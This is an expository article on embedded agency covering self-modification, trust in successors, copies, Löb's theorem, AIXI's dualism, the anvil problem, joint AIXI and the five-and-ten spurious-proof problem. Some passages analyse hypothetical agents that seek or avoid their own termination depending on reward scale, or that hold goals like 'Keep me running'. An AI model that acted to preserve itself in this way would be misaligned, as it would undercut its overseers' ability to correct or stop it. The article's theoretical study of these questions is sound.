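# Self-modification and the recognition of successors and copies by embedded agents

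## What changes when an agent is part of the world it models

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most mathematical models place the agent outside the world it acts on, connected to it only through observations and actions. Real agents are *embedded agents*, meaning that they are physical parts of the world they model and act on. A robot, for example, takes up floor space, its program is stored in a memory chip that the robot itself or someone else could overwrite, and the machine next to it may run the same program.

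An embedded agent faces two problems. It can rewrite itself or build a *successor* (a later system that carries on its work), so it needs some reason to think that the result will serve its goal. It also has to work out which objects in the world are itself. An agent outside the world it models has neither problem, because its actions cannot change it and the world contains no copies of it.

### The player outside the game and the robot inside the world

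In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the difference with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, so he may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game would do with a given input. He does not need to think about himself. The game does not contain him and cannot change him, so he can choose the best inputs while treating himself as an "unchanging indivisible atom".

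Emmy is a robot who lives in the world she is trying to improve. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei *dualistic* (others say Cartesian), and they find the same assumption throughout the best current theories of rational agency, including AIXI, an idealised learning agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. The assumption is easy to miss because it is usually built into the notation. The 2016 paper *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* notes that in the standard setup an agent's actions affect only the environment. Emmy's actions can also affect Emmy herself. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications.

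Emmy has no fixed input and output channels. Alexei's controller separates his decisions from their effects in the game, whereas Emmy's choice is itself a fact about her environment. Only one of her possible actions ever happens, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she "chooses" the best one. The problem is harder if a second robot with the same program and experiences stands across the room. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy should then act as if she were controlling both robots, and answer that it depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

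Emmy's world is also larger than she is. An exact model of it would have to include an exact model of her, which would have to include the model. One reader of the online version of *Embedded Agency* objected that many fractals contain perfect miniatures of themselves, so a part can in principle represent the whole. Another replied that this requires infinitely many points, and real computers have finite memory. The reply seems right, but Demski and Garrabrant point out a loophole. Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, whose description could be quite short, but be able to work out only a rough outline of what follows from them.

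The remaining complications arise inside Emmy. She can reason about herself and improve herself, so she needs to know that a change is an improvement and that it preserves her goals. She is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. These parts can break or work against each other, for instance when a subroutine she started to solve a small problem pursues it at the expense of the larger one.

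Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four items on the list as separate. Emmy can improve herself because she has parts. A world sufficiently larger than Emmy has room for copies of her, and those copies leave her without well-defined input and output channels. This last connection matters most for the question of what counts as oneself, because copies are a normal consequence of living in a big world and a theory with no place for them is incomplete.

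### The vocabulary of choice and belief

A *history* is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after each possible history, and a *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Before it has seen anything, the agent has a *prior*, an assignment of probabilities to possible worlds. The worlds that get some probability make up its *hypothesis class*. It then learns by Bayes' rule,

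$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)},$$

which raises the probability of a hypothesis $h$ when $h$ predicted the evidence $e$ better than the rivals did. If $P(h)$ starts at zero it stays at zero, whatever the evidence. Guarantees about Bayesian learners therefore often assume *realizability*: the true world is somewhere in the hypothesis class. Alexei satisfies this by storing every game he might be playing. Emmy cannot store even one complete world, and Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong without the assumption, from badly calibrated probabilities to beliefs that oscillate forever.

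To choose an action, an agent needs a decision theory as well as beliefs and a utility function. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best causal effects. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), it chooses the act it would most like to learn it had done. The two theories agree in most situations but diverge when an agent has copies. Suppose two robots run the same program in separate rooms, each cares only about its own time, and each can spend one minute on a chore that saves the other two minutes. If they follow CDT, each reasons that the chore takes a minute of its own time and has no effect on what the other does, so both skip it. If they follow EDT, each does the chore because it reasons that its twin will almost certainly do the same, leaving both a minute ahead.

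CDT treats a copy that exists only in someone's head the same way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes a blackmailer who works out from an agent's original source code whether that agent would pay. The agent pays because CDT treats the "copy" in the blackmailer's reasoning as causally disconnected from the agent. Whether one thinks this is a mistake depends largely on whether one thinks the copy is, in the relevant sense, the agent.

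### Löb's theorem

An agent that reasons by proof and is part of its own subject matter will eventually want to prove things about its own proofs. *Löb's theorem* limits how far it can get. The theorem applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which are strong enough to express statements about what they themselves can prove. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and Martin Löb answered in 1955. He showed that if PA proves $\Box P \to P$, then PA proves $P$, where $\Box P$ stands for "PA proves $P$".

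PA can prove "if PA proves this statement, then it is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, uses the example "1 + 2 = 5". If PA could prove "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5", it would also prove that 1 + 2 = 5. The argument below follows the version in Arbital's *Proof of Löb's theorem*.

1. Build a sentence $S$ that amounts to "if PA proves $S$, then 1 + 2 = 5". Sentences can refer to themselves in this way because PA can encode sentences as numbers.
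2. Suppose PA proves $S$. Checking a proof is mechanical, so PA also proves that it proves $S$. Feed that fact into $S$ and out comes a proof of 1 + 2 = 5. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves: "if PA proves $S$, then PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5".
3. Now bring in the modest conditional, which by assumption PA also proves. Chained to the sentence in step 2, it gives: "if PA proves $S$, then 1 + 2 = 5".
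4. That sentence is $S$. So PA has proved $S$, and it can also prove that it has. By step 3, it proves that 1 + 2 = 5.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove that 1 + 2 = 5, so it cannot prove the conditional "if PA proves that 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5" either. Yet the conditional is true when seen from outside PA, because its "if" part is false. Arbital attributes this gap to the meaning of "provable" inside PA, which is "there is a number that encodes a proof". PA's axioms do not rule out nonstandard numbers that encode "proofs" with infinitely many steps. Replacing 1 + 2 = 5 with a contradiction gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

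*Löb's theorem and computer programs* illustrates the theorem with a program that searches for a proof of a given statement and halts only if it finds one. If it searches for a proof of $\Box P \to P$ in PA, it will run forever unless PA proves $P$ itself.

Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to Löb's theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation where much of this theory began. In a passage reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), LaVictoire writes that the theorem matters to a robot because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises "when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe". A proof-based agent would like to accept whatever its later self proves, simply because its later self has proved it. By Löb's theorem, if both use the same proof system, the agent cannot prove in general that what its later self proves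 is true. Demski and Garrabrant call the resulting difficulty with trusting successors the Löbian obstacle.

### Future selves, successors and agent-moments

Demski and Garrabrant argue that preserving its own goals and building a successor that shares them are the same problem for an embedded agent, though people treat keeping to their own goals and raising an heir as very different tasks. For such an agent, they write, "the future self is not privileged"; it is another part of the environment to model and influence. At noon, a robot can decide which program will run at one o'clock in its own body, or which will run in a new body it is assembling. In both cases, the resulting system will act when the noon robot can no longer intervene, so the robot needs to judge beforehand whether that system will pursue the robot's goal and reason well.

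The view that self-modification and building a successor pose the same delegation problem is counterintuitive mostly because humans change themselves all the time but cannot clone themselves and edit the clone. For software, copying is about as easy as editing. The two acts still differ in how many systems they leave in the world. A robot that overwrites its program leaves one, while a robot that builds a successor may leave two, and each then has to decide how to deal with the other.

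Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, supply terms that fit the picture. An *agent-moment* is an agent at the point of a single decision. An agent over time is a collection of agent-moments that we group together into a single identity. One agent-moment *trusts* another when it would not prefer to modify it, given the chance, and a claim of trust always refers to some particular set of possible modifications. The robot at noon might be content with every change to its later self that a new battery could bring about, and not with the changes that a hacker could. (A property that earlier agent-moments trust later ones to keep is said to tile.)

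This definition of trust does not depend on how agent-moments are grouped into agents. Demski and colleagues also apply it to agent-moments that belong to different agents, such as a human and an AI system. The noon robot can therefore assess whether it trusts the one o'clock robot without first determining whether they are the same robot.

Philosophers have worked with similar units. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes "person-stages", slices of a person with no extension in time, and discusses what makes different slices belong to one person. *Time-slice rationality* rebuilds the norms of rational belief without relying on that connection. Under the familiar principle of Reflection, people should defer to the beliefs they expect to have later. *Time-slice rationality* replaces this with a rule to defer to anyone they take to be an expert. People should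 then defer to their future selves only if they expect those selves to be better informed, just as they would with a stranger. This is very close to what Demski and Garrabrant say about embedded agents, although *Time-slice rationality* is about human belief.

### Whether to change, and what counts as oneself

Whether an agent should change itself and which things in the world count as that agent are separate questions, and either can arise without the other. A robot can rank possible successors by how many parcels they would deliver without deciding whether any of them is the same agent. A robot whose program nobody will ever change may still need to know whether the machine in the next room runs the same code, because under EDT the answer can change what it should do.

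When an agent's goal refers to the agent itself, how well a successor serves that goal depends on whether the successor counts as the same agent. An agent with the goal "Keep me running" cannot score a successor without a way to determine whether it would be "me", whereas the goal "Deliver the parcels" does not specify who delivers them.

Derek Parfit made the hard version of that puzzle famous for human beings. A surgeon divides a person's brain and puts each half into a new body, and both people who wake up have the original's memories, character and plans. As Parfit describes it in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, the case seems to involve three people: the original and the two who wake up. Each of the two is the same kind of person as the original, and as mentally similar to the original as anyone is to themselves a day earlier. But they cannot both be *numerically identical* to the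 original, meaning one and the same person, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are two people. Picking only one of them as the original would be arbitrary.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, rather than identity. *What Matters in Survival* defines R as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. R can branch, so one person can be R-related to two later people. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Parfit's favourite reply to the question of which of the two is the original is "There is no answer", and nothing important depends on it.

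The philosopher David Lewis held that one can agree with Parfit about continuity and still say, with common sense, that identity is what matters. Parfit replied that the two views cannot be combined. *Fission, sameness, and survival* later objected that, by Parfit's own specifications, R holds across the branches as well as along them, so the person on the left would survive as the person on the right. For human beings, that seems like a reason to revise the definition, but it is less clearly absurd for programs. Two copies that started from the same memory an hour ago may have excellent reason to treat each other's choices as closely tied to their own, as the EDT robots did with their chores. Parfit's case does establish that, for programs, "which one is me?" may have no answer even when every relevant fact is known, and the case arises routinely for them because anyone can copy a file.

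### A warehouse robot and six candidates

Take a robot that works in a warehouse and runs a program P. Its goal is to get parcels to the loading dock on time. Six systems are candidates for being its copy, its successor or its continuation:

- (a) P on a second machine;
- (b) P rewritten, with different code but the same output for every possible history;
- (c) P with a better planner and the same goal;
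- (d) P restarted with false memories, so that its record of what it has seen and done does not match what happened;
- (e) an unrelated program, the work of strangers, with the same goal;
- (f) P with one line changed so that its goal differs: a flipped sign, say, that makes it prize late parcels over punctual ones.

Candidates (a), (b) and (d) all have P's policy. A policy is a rule from histories to actions, and (d) applies the same rule to a history that never took place, so it will go off to fetch parcels that left yesterday. Demski and colleagues build this into their formalism by counting memory as part of what an agent observes. Someone who thinks (d) is no longer the same robot must therefore point to something other than its policy, most naturally the broken link between its memories and their causes. Parfit's R requires that kind of link.

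P cannot easily establish that (b) behaves as P does, because no general procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they behave alike. P might still be sure of (b) if it wrote (b) itself, in small steps that each provably leave the behaviour unchanged. P cannot verify (c) this way. If P could foresee each of (c)'s moves, it would already have the better plans and would gain little but speed by switching. It has to rely on general facts about (c), such as what (c) aims at and how soundly it reasons, and here Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle.

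The sharpest contrast is between (e) and (f). Comparing source code line by line would put (f) almost level with (a) and put (e) last. Comparing ancestry would do the same, because (f) descends from P and (e) does not. P's utility function ranks (e) above (f). If only one of them could run the warehouse overnight, P should choose (e), the strangers' program, provided it is competent. It does not follow that P should regard (e) as itself. Suppose P needs to predict what a machine hidden behind the shelving is about to do. P's own inclinations are good evidence about (b) facing the same situation. They may be hardly any evidence about (e), which is trying to get the same parcels to the same dock but could do it in a completely different way.

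## AIXI, an agent that assumes it stands outside its world

AIXI is the best-known mathematical model of a dualistic agent. Hutter introduced it in 2000 to describe how an agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it initially knows nothing about. Nobody can run AIXI, but its definition is exact, so one can see which part of it places the agent outside its world.

### Predicting and planning

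AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ and receives a *percept* $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. AIXI tries to collect as much reward as possible. The warehouse robot fits this scheme if its actions are motor commands, its observations are camera images, and its reward is one point for each parcel that arrives on time.

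The predictive half of AIXI comes from Ray Solomonoff, who devised a general method of sequence prediction around 1960. Take a universal computer $U$, one that can run any program, and feed it random coin flips as its program. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string $x$ is the probability that the output begins with $x$:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)},$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so strings with short programs get high probability. The predicted probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. If a computable probability law generates the data, these predictions converge to the true ones. According to Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, they do so very fast: if a predictor that knew the law would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's makes at most $E$ plus a term of order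 $\sqrt{E}$.

AIXI needs hypotheses about a world that responds to actions. Its hypotheses are environments that take in actions and give out percepts, with no percept depending on a later action. Let $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ be the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. AIXI mixes all of its environments together:

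$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. The sum covers every computable environment, plus others whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below.

Learning is then ordinary Bayesian updating. Say the loading door opens every time the robot pushes it in one environment, and with probability 1/2 on each push in another. If their shortest programs are 20 and 22 bits long, the first environment starts with four times the weight of the second. After three pushes and three openings, the odds are 32 to 1 in favor of the first, because three openings in a row had a probability of 1/8 in the second. If the door then stays shut once, the first environment's weight drops to zero.

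AIXI's dualism is visible in the double bar, which separates the percepts on its left from the actions on its right. Environments predict the percepts but take the actions as given. An environment therefore gains weight by predicting percepts well, and the actions themselves are not evidence for or against it.

To plan up to a final cycle $m$, AIXI chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

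AIXI chooses an action by working backwards from the final cycle. For every history that could lead up to that cycle, it finds the last action with the highest expected reward. It then takes those choices as settled, finds the best action one cycle earlier, and continues back to the present. Each later "max" in the formula stands for a decision that AIXI has yet to make. The formula assumes that AIXI will take the best action, rather than predicting its decision from anything in the world.

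For pure prediction, the choice of the universal computer $U$ changes error bounds only by a constant. No such theorem is known for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses unlucky or adversarial choices of $U$ that make AIXI misbehave drastically. An acting agent is more vulnerable to a bad choice of $U$ than a predictor is, because an agent that never tries an action never sees the data that would correct its beliefs about that action.

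### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

No program can compute $M(x)$, because that would require determining which of the programs still running will eventually print $x$, which means solving the halting problem. A program can add up the weights of those that have printed $x$ so far, but it cannot compute how much weight is missing. Any predictor that learns every computable sequence must be uncomputable. If such a predictor were computable, another program could run it and always output the bit to which it assigns a lower probability. That program would produce a computable sequence that the predictor never learns.

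AIXI must also compare the values of actions. Leike and Hutter prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI is not even *limit computable*, which means that no program can make successive guesses at its policy that eventually settle on the right answer. One reason is that two actions may be exactly tied, and establishing a tie can take infinitely long. A version that accepts actions within a small margin of the best and uses a slightly different definition of long-run value is limit computable.

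Even this weaker version is harder to compute than the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. If a machine in the warehouse really ran AIXI, the robot's percepts would depend on a process that, in general, none of its hypotheses can reproduce, so realizability would fail. A second machine running the same program, candidate (a), would make realizability fail for the same reason as the first.

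Adding more powerful environments does not help by itself. Suppose every environment could consult an oracle that solves the halting problem. A program with that oracle could compute the predictions of the old mixture, but not those of the best mixture for the enlarged class. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same gap reappears with any deterministic oracle. (Reflective oracles, which answer some questions at random, avoid the regress.)

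### The anvil problem

In a March 2008 comment that Fox quotes in *Anvil Problem*, Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and a computable relative of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads" out of curiosity. He reasoned that neither can represent an outside event changing its own computation.

Suppose an approximation of AIXI runs on a circuit board in the warehouse robot's chest. The environments it considers can include an anvil, the chest, the board and the camera image that would follow if the anvil fell, but not the fact that the board produces the robot's choices. Under the planning formula, the robot still takes the best possible action after the impact, even in an environment where the board lies in pieces, much as Alexei could keep pressing buttons from his sofa after watching his character's head get crushed.

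Bensinger (2014) argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that the underlying problem is that Solomonoff induction is Cartesian. A computable approximation would still be a physical object, and its environment could affect it drastically in ways it could not see. Bensinger lists three symptoms: immortalism, preference solipsism (roughly, caring only about one's own inputs) and a lack of self-improvement. Because of the third, AIXI cannot account for the benefit of the better planner in candidate (c), the robot, since its formula already assumes that every future choice will be optimal.

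The claim that AIXI assumes it is immortal needs qualifying, because its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. This happens because some programs print a string and then halt or run forever without printing more. A distribution that can lose probability in this way is called a *semimeasure*. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing probability as the agent's estimate of how likely it is to die, meaning that it will receive no more percepts and take no more actions. The paper proves that for a reward-maximising agent, death is equivalent to entering a state that gives zero reward forever.

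Whether AIXI avoids or seeks death therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of reward scale. If the robot receives 0.6 points every cycle, it loses all its future reward by dying. If one point is subtracted from every reward, it receives −0.4 each cycle, and death is better because it counts as zero. Normally, shifting all rewards by a constant doesn't change what an agent does. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that already knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards are non-negative and seeks it when they are negative.

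They also show that AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying falls to zero along the history it actually experiences, whatever the true risk, because each new percept is evidence against hypotheses in which the percepts might stop. AIXI can still assign a high probability of death to actions it has not taken, so it might avoid the anvil. But it is not guaranteed to connect the end of its percepts with the board in its chest. If the anvil only damages the board, so that the camera keeps running while the robot acts at random, this does not count as "death" in this sense, and AIXI has no direct way to represent it.

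### Learning from interference

Hutter doubts that AIXI would drop the anvil, since people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly got along fine. But people can also learn that thought is physical from the effects of interfering with a brain. Whether AIXI could learn this depends on how one defines its behaviour *off-policy*, after a history that contains actions it would not have chosen. Fox's page cites an argument that a careful redefinition by Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, may patch the anvil problem in practice.

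Suppose engineers attach an electrode to the board that makes the robot turn left when the program has chosen right. The obvious extension of AIXI takes "left" from the record and plans the best continuation, as if it will control every later action. It judges possible environments by how well they predict what follows a left turn, not by whether they predict that the electrode would cause one. AIXI therefore could not learn about the danger of the anvil from any amount of harmless tampering.

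Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions and works out from the percepts which actions AIXI would have chosen in each past cycle. It then plans from that reconstructed history, in which the robot chose right and the camera showed it going left. Environments can explain this mismatch, and those that contain a law about electrodes explain it well.

The formal result covers any corruption rule $f$ that replaces intended actions with others. Let $\mu$ be the real environment and let $\mu_f$ be an environment that receives the intended actions, corrupts them according to $f$ and then behaves like $\mu$. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy and $\pi_{\text{off}}$ the revised one, then

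$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi},$$

where $V$ is expected total reward and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the revised policy with its actions corrupted. The revised agent with an electrode in its circuits earns exactly what an untouched AIXI would earn in a world that scrambles its commands. If $\mu$ and $f$ are computable, so is $\mu_f$, and AIXI can learn it like any other environment. After some careful tampering, the agent could infer that a crushed board would corrupt its actions permanently.

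This seems a good answer to the anvil problem as Yudkowsky posed it, provided that engineers do the tampering before they give the robot any anvils. It is not a theory of embedded agency, because the agent learns how the world interferes with its choices but still has no hypothesis in which the board produces them. A real approximation would also choose worse actions than AIXI, and better ones with more computing power, but Wyeth could not prove that it would value the extra power. The change also doesn't help candidate (d), the robot with false memories, because the reconstruction assumes that remembered percepts are accurate.

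### Joint AIXI and actions as evidence

A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to make its hypotheses explain the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that people usually assumed this would fail but had not proved it. They define *joint AIXI*, which applies the universal distribution to the whole history, actions included:

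$$\xi_U(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(a_1e_1\dots a_te_t).$$

Each $\nu_i$ is now a semimeasure over complete histories with prior weight $w_i$. To evaluate an action $a_t$ after a history $h$, joint AIXI uses the conditional probability $\xi_U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$ of the next percept. In that calculation, hypothesis $i$ has the weight

$$w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\xi_U(h\,a_t)}.$$

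The action $a_t$ appears inside $\nu_i$, so when the agent considers an action, hypotheses that assigned it high probability gain weight. In ordinary AIXI, the corresponding weights depend only on how well each environment predicted past percepts.

For example, suppose two hypotheses about the warehouse are equally likely so far. In one, the floor is icy and the robot brakes at the next corner with probability 0.8. In the other, the floor is dry and it brakes with probability 0.2. Taking the corner fast earns 10 points on a dry floor and nothing on ice, while braking earns 7 on either. Ordinary AIXI puts the chance of ice at 0.5 whichever action it considers, so it values speeding at 5 points and brakes. Joint AIXI treats going fast as evidence of a dry floor. Given that action, it puts the chance of ice at 0.2, so it values speeding at 8 points and speeds.

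This is evidential decision theory applied one action at a time. It looks like a mistake here, because driving fast does not dry the floor, but it looks more sensible for the two robots with the chore. Under a hypothesis in which both robots follow the same rule, each robot's choice is evidence about the other's, as it should be when they run the same program. Joint AIXI has no separate test for whether something is a copy. It relies on the correlations in its hypotheses, which can link its actions to a twin's actions or to the weather.

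The effect disappears if the prior treats agent and environment as independent. Wyeth and Hutter show that when each hypothesis pairs a policy with an environment and is weighted by the product of their separate weights, the policy terms cancel, leaving AIXI's original mixture up to a constant factor. Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy, makes this independence assumption. Wyeth and Hutter also describe a hybrid that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts, which seems to rely partly on causal and partly on evidential reasoning.

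Joint AIXI plans ahead, but when it predicts the next percept, it conditions only on the actions up to that point, not on what it intends to do afterwards.

### Failing to learn an echo

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in one of the simplest possible environments, which has two actions, 0 and 1, and no observations. The reward is the agent's last action, so the best policy is to choose 1 every time.

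Ordinary AIXI's mixture learns to predict this echo whatever the agent does. The echo is one of the environments in the mixture and starts with some fixed positive weight $w$. Because the echo environment assigns probability 1 to the correct percepts, the mixture never assigns the correct sequence a probability below $w$. That probability is the product of the mixture's predictions for each percept, and over infinitely many percepts it can stay at or above $w$ only if the predictions approach 1.

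For joint AIXI, this product falls to zero on at least one action sequence. The proof relies on *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which studied sequences in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. Although this pattern is simple, the paper proved that on some of these sequences the Solomonoff prior's probability for the repeated bit does not converge to 1.

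Their construction builds a trap for the predictor:

1. Fix a number $n$ and begin with an empty string $z$.
2. Run the approximation of $M$ from below. Whenever it gives some continuation $zb$ a probability above $2^{-n}$, extend $z$ with the opposite bit. Each such step uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the total probability, so the process must stop.
3. When it stops, the two continuations of $z$ have at most $2\cdot 2^{-n}$ of probability between them. But $z$ itself has far more, because a short program that knows only $n$ can generate it. Its probability is at least of order $1/n^2$.
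4. Join such strings together for larger and larger $n$, then write every bit twice.

For $n=20$, ignoring constant factors, $z$ has a probability of about 1/400, and its continuations together have about 1/500,000. Nearly all the probability of $z$ is therefore the probability that the sequence ends there. After the doubling, ending still has a substantial share of the probability at infinitely many even positions.

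So joint AIXI's predictor does not come to expect the wrong reward. But if the missing probability is interpreted as the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues do, the agent keeps assigning a substantial probability to its own death at moments when nothing is wrong. Lattimore and colleagues add that the probability of the correct bit never falls below some positive constant.

### Recovery by normalisation

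The remedy is to condition on the sequence continuing. *Normalisation* divides the probability of each next symbol by the total probability of all possible next symbols:

$$\hat{\xi}_U(b\mid x)=\frac{\xi_U(xb)}{\sum_{c}\xi_U(xc)}.$$

Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised predictor learns any computable pattern within a sequence, even if no computable process generates the rest. Wyeth and Hutter extend this result to agents. If the environment is deterministic and the percepts never stop, the probability that normalised joint AIXI assigns to the actual next percept converges to 1 for any action sequence.

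The 2011 proof depends on a lemma from a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could not find a public version, but they give a different argument for patterns that a program can check on every string, which include the echo. They also show that even on repeated bits, the normalised predictor's errors can add up to infinity, although they shrink towards zero. With the kind of prior that ordinary AIXI uses, which takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts, the total error on a computable deterministic rule stays below a constant that depends on the length of the rule's program. Trying to explain its own actions can therefore increase an agent's total prediction error, at least in the worst case.

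The question is still open for environments that involve chance. Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result is unlikely to extend to them. Kusum proves a stochastic version for a predictor with a reflective oracle, but this does not settle the question for the ordinary predictor.

### What the deployed agent would do

Both theorems let an adversary choose the actions. Wyeth and Hutter assume this because joint AIXI, like AIXI, selects its actions by a calculation harder than anything in its hypothesis class. The history therefore does not come from the distribution the agent believes in, and no known theorem can be used to predict its actions. Assuming the worst case is safe in a proof that the agent learns, but much harder to justify in a proof that it fails to learn, since a deployed agent would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that makes it fail.

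In the echo environment, if joint AIXI ever settles on action 1, its history from then on is all 1s. The whole history is then computable, so Solomonoff's original guarantee applies even without normalisation. This gives some reason for optimism, but nobody has proved that joint AIXI does settle. The sequences on which the predictor fails are uncomputable and look very contrived, but joint AIXI's own policy need not be computable either, so we cannot assume that no agent would produce them.

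*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes joint AIXI as an illustration of how this approach to embeddedness fails, not as a proposed solution. That matches its authors' aims, but they proved that prediction fails under hostile conditions, not that the agent behaves badly. The positive theorem doesn't settle how the agent behaves either, because it covers only the percept that follows the action taken, and the agent's choice also depends on what it predicts for the actions it rejects. For example, a robot that has pressed 1 a million times and never pressed 0 has no data on what would happen if it pressed 0.

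## The five-and-ten problem, where an agent reasons about its own choice

An agent that can read its own program may prove that it will not take some action, and it can then prove anything about what would happen if it did. In the simplest case, the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent that wants only money can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill.

This is easy for AIXI because it never has to predict its own action. But an embedded agent can reason about which bill it will take as it would about any other fact.

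### Two programs and a spurious proof

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code:

```
U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5:  return 5

A():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x and y are 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y: return 5
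    otherwise: return 10
```

The agent A takes the five if its search for proofs goes on long enough. This is surprising because A takes the five only if it has proved that the five pays more. The five pays less, so one would expect A to find no such proof and take the ten.

Let $F$ be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The following argument uses Peano arithmetic (PA) as the agent's proof system.

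1. Suppose PA proves $F$.
2. Then A's search turns up a proof with $x=5$ and $y=0$. Since 5 is more than 0, A returns 5.
3. U returns whatever A returns, so U returns 5. The first half of $F$ is true.
4. A does not return 10. In logic, an "if … then" sentence with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of $F$ is true as well.
5. So if PA proves $F$, then $F$ is true. Steps 1 to 4 need nothing beyond the source code of the two programs, so PA can go through them itself. It therefore proves $\Box F \to F$.
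6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $F$.
7. A finds a proof and returns 5.

The argument up to step 5 shows only that if $F$ had a proof, $F$ would be true. By Löb's theorem, $F$ therefore does have a proof, and that proof leads the agent to make the choice that makes $F$ true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. It contains no error for the agent to find by thinking longer. PA also proves, directly from the code of U, that if A() = 10 then U() = 10. The two conditionals about the ten are compatible because A never returns 10.

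The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a version of the problem without any proof theory. An agent knows that it always picks the larger sum. It supposes that it takes the five, infers that five dollars must be more than ten, and takes the five. The agent's error, which is easier to see in this version, is to use a fact about how it chooses as evidence about what the bills are worth.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, since a proof can only lead it to take the five. A fairer agent would search for proofs of what both actions pay, shortest first, and take the better action according to the first proof it finds. That agent takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes how easily this can change if U runs a long calculation before paying out the ten. A genuine proof has to include the calculation,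 while a spurious proof can skip it and so may be shorter. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might take the five, which would be the right choice, because of a spurious proof.

The same post describes an agent that accepts proofs from another program and acts on any that are valid. The other program can give it a spurious proof, which passes every check. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) treats this as a weakness that an adversary could exploit.

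### When an agent knows what it will do

Once PA proves that A() is not 10, it also proves "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 10 then U() = 1,000,000". The value the agent assigns to the ten is then arbitrary and depends on which proof it finds first.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how an agent can end up taking the five. The agent has an oracle for whether PA proves a given statement. For each action, it goes down a list of possible payoffs, asks the oracle whether PA proves that the action leads to that payoff, and records the first payoff for which the answer is "yes". Suppose the list for the five starts with 5 and the list for the ten starts with 0. If PA proved that the agent won't take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and it would take the five. The proof's conclusion would therefore be true, and by Löb's theorem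 such a proof exists.

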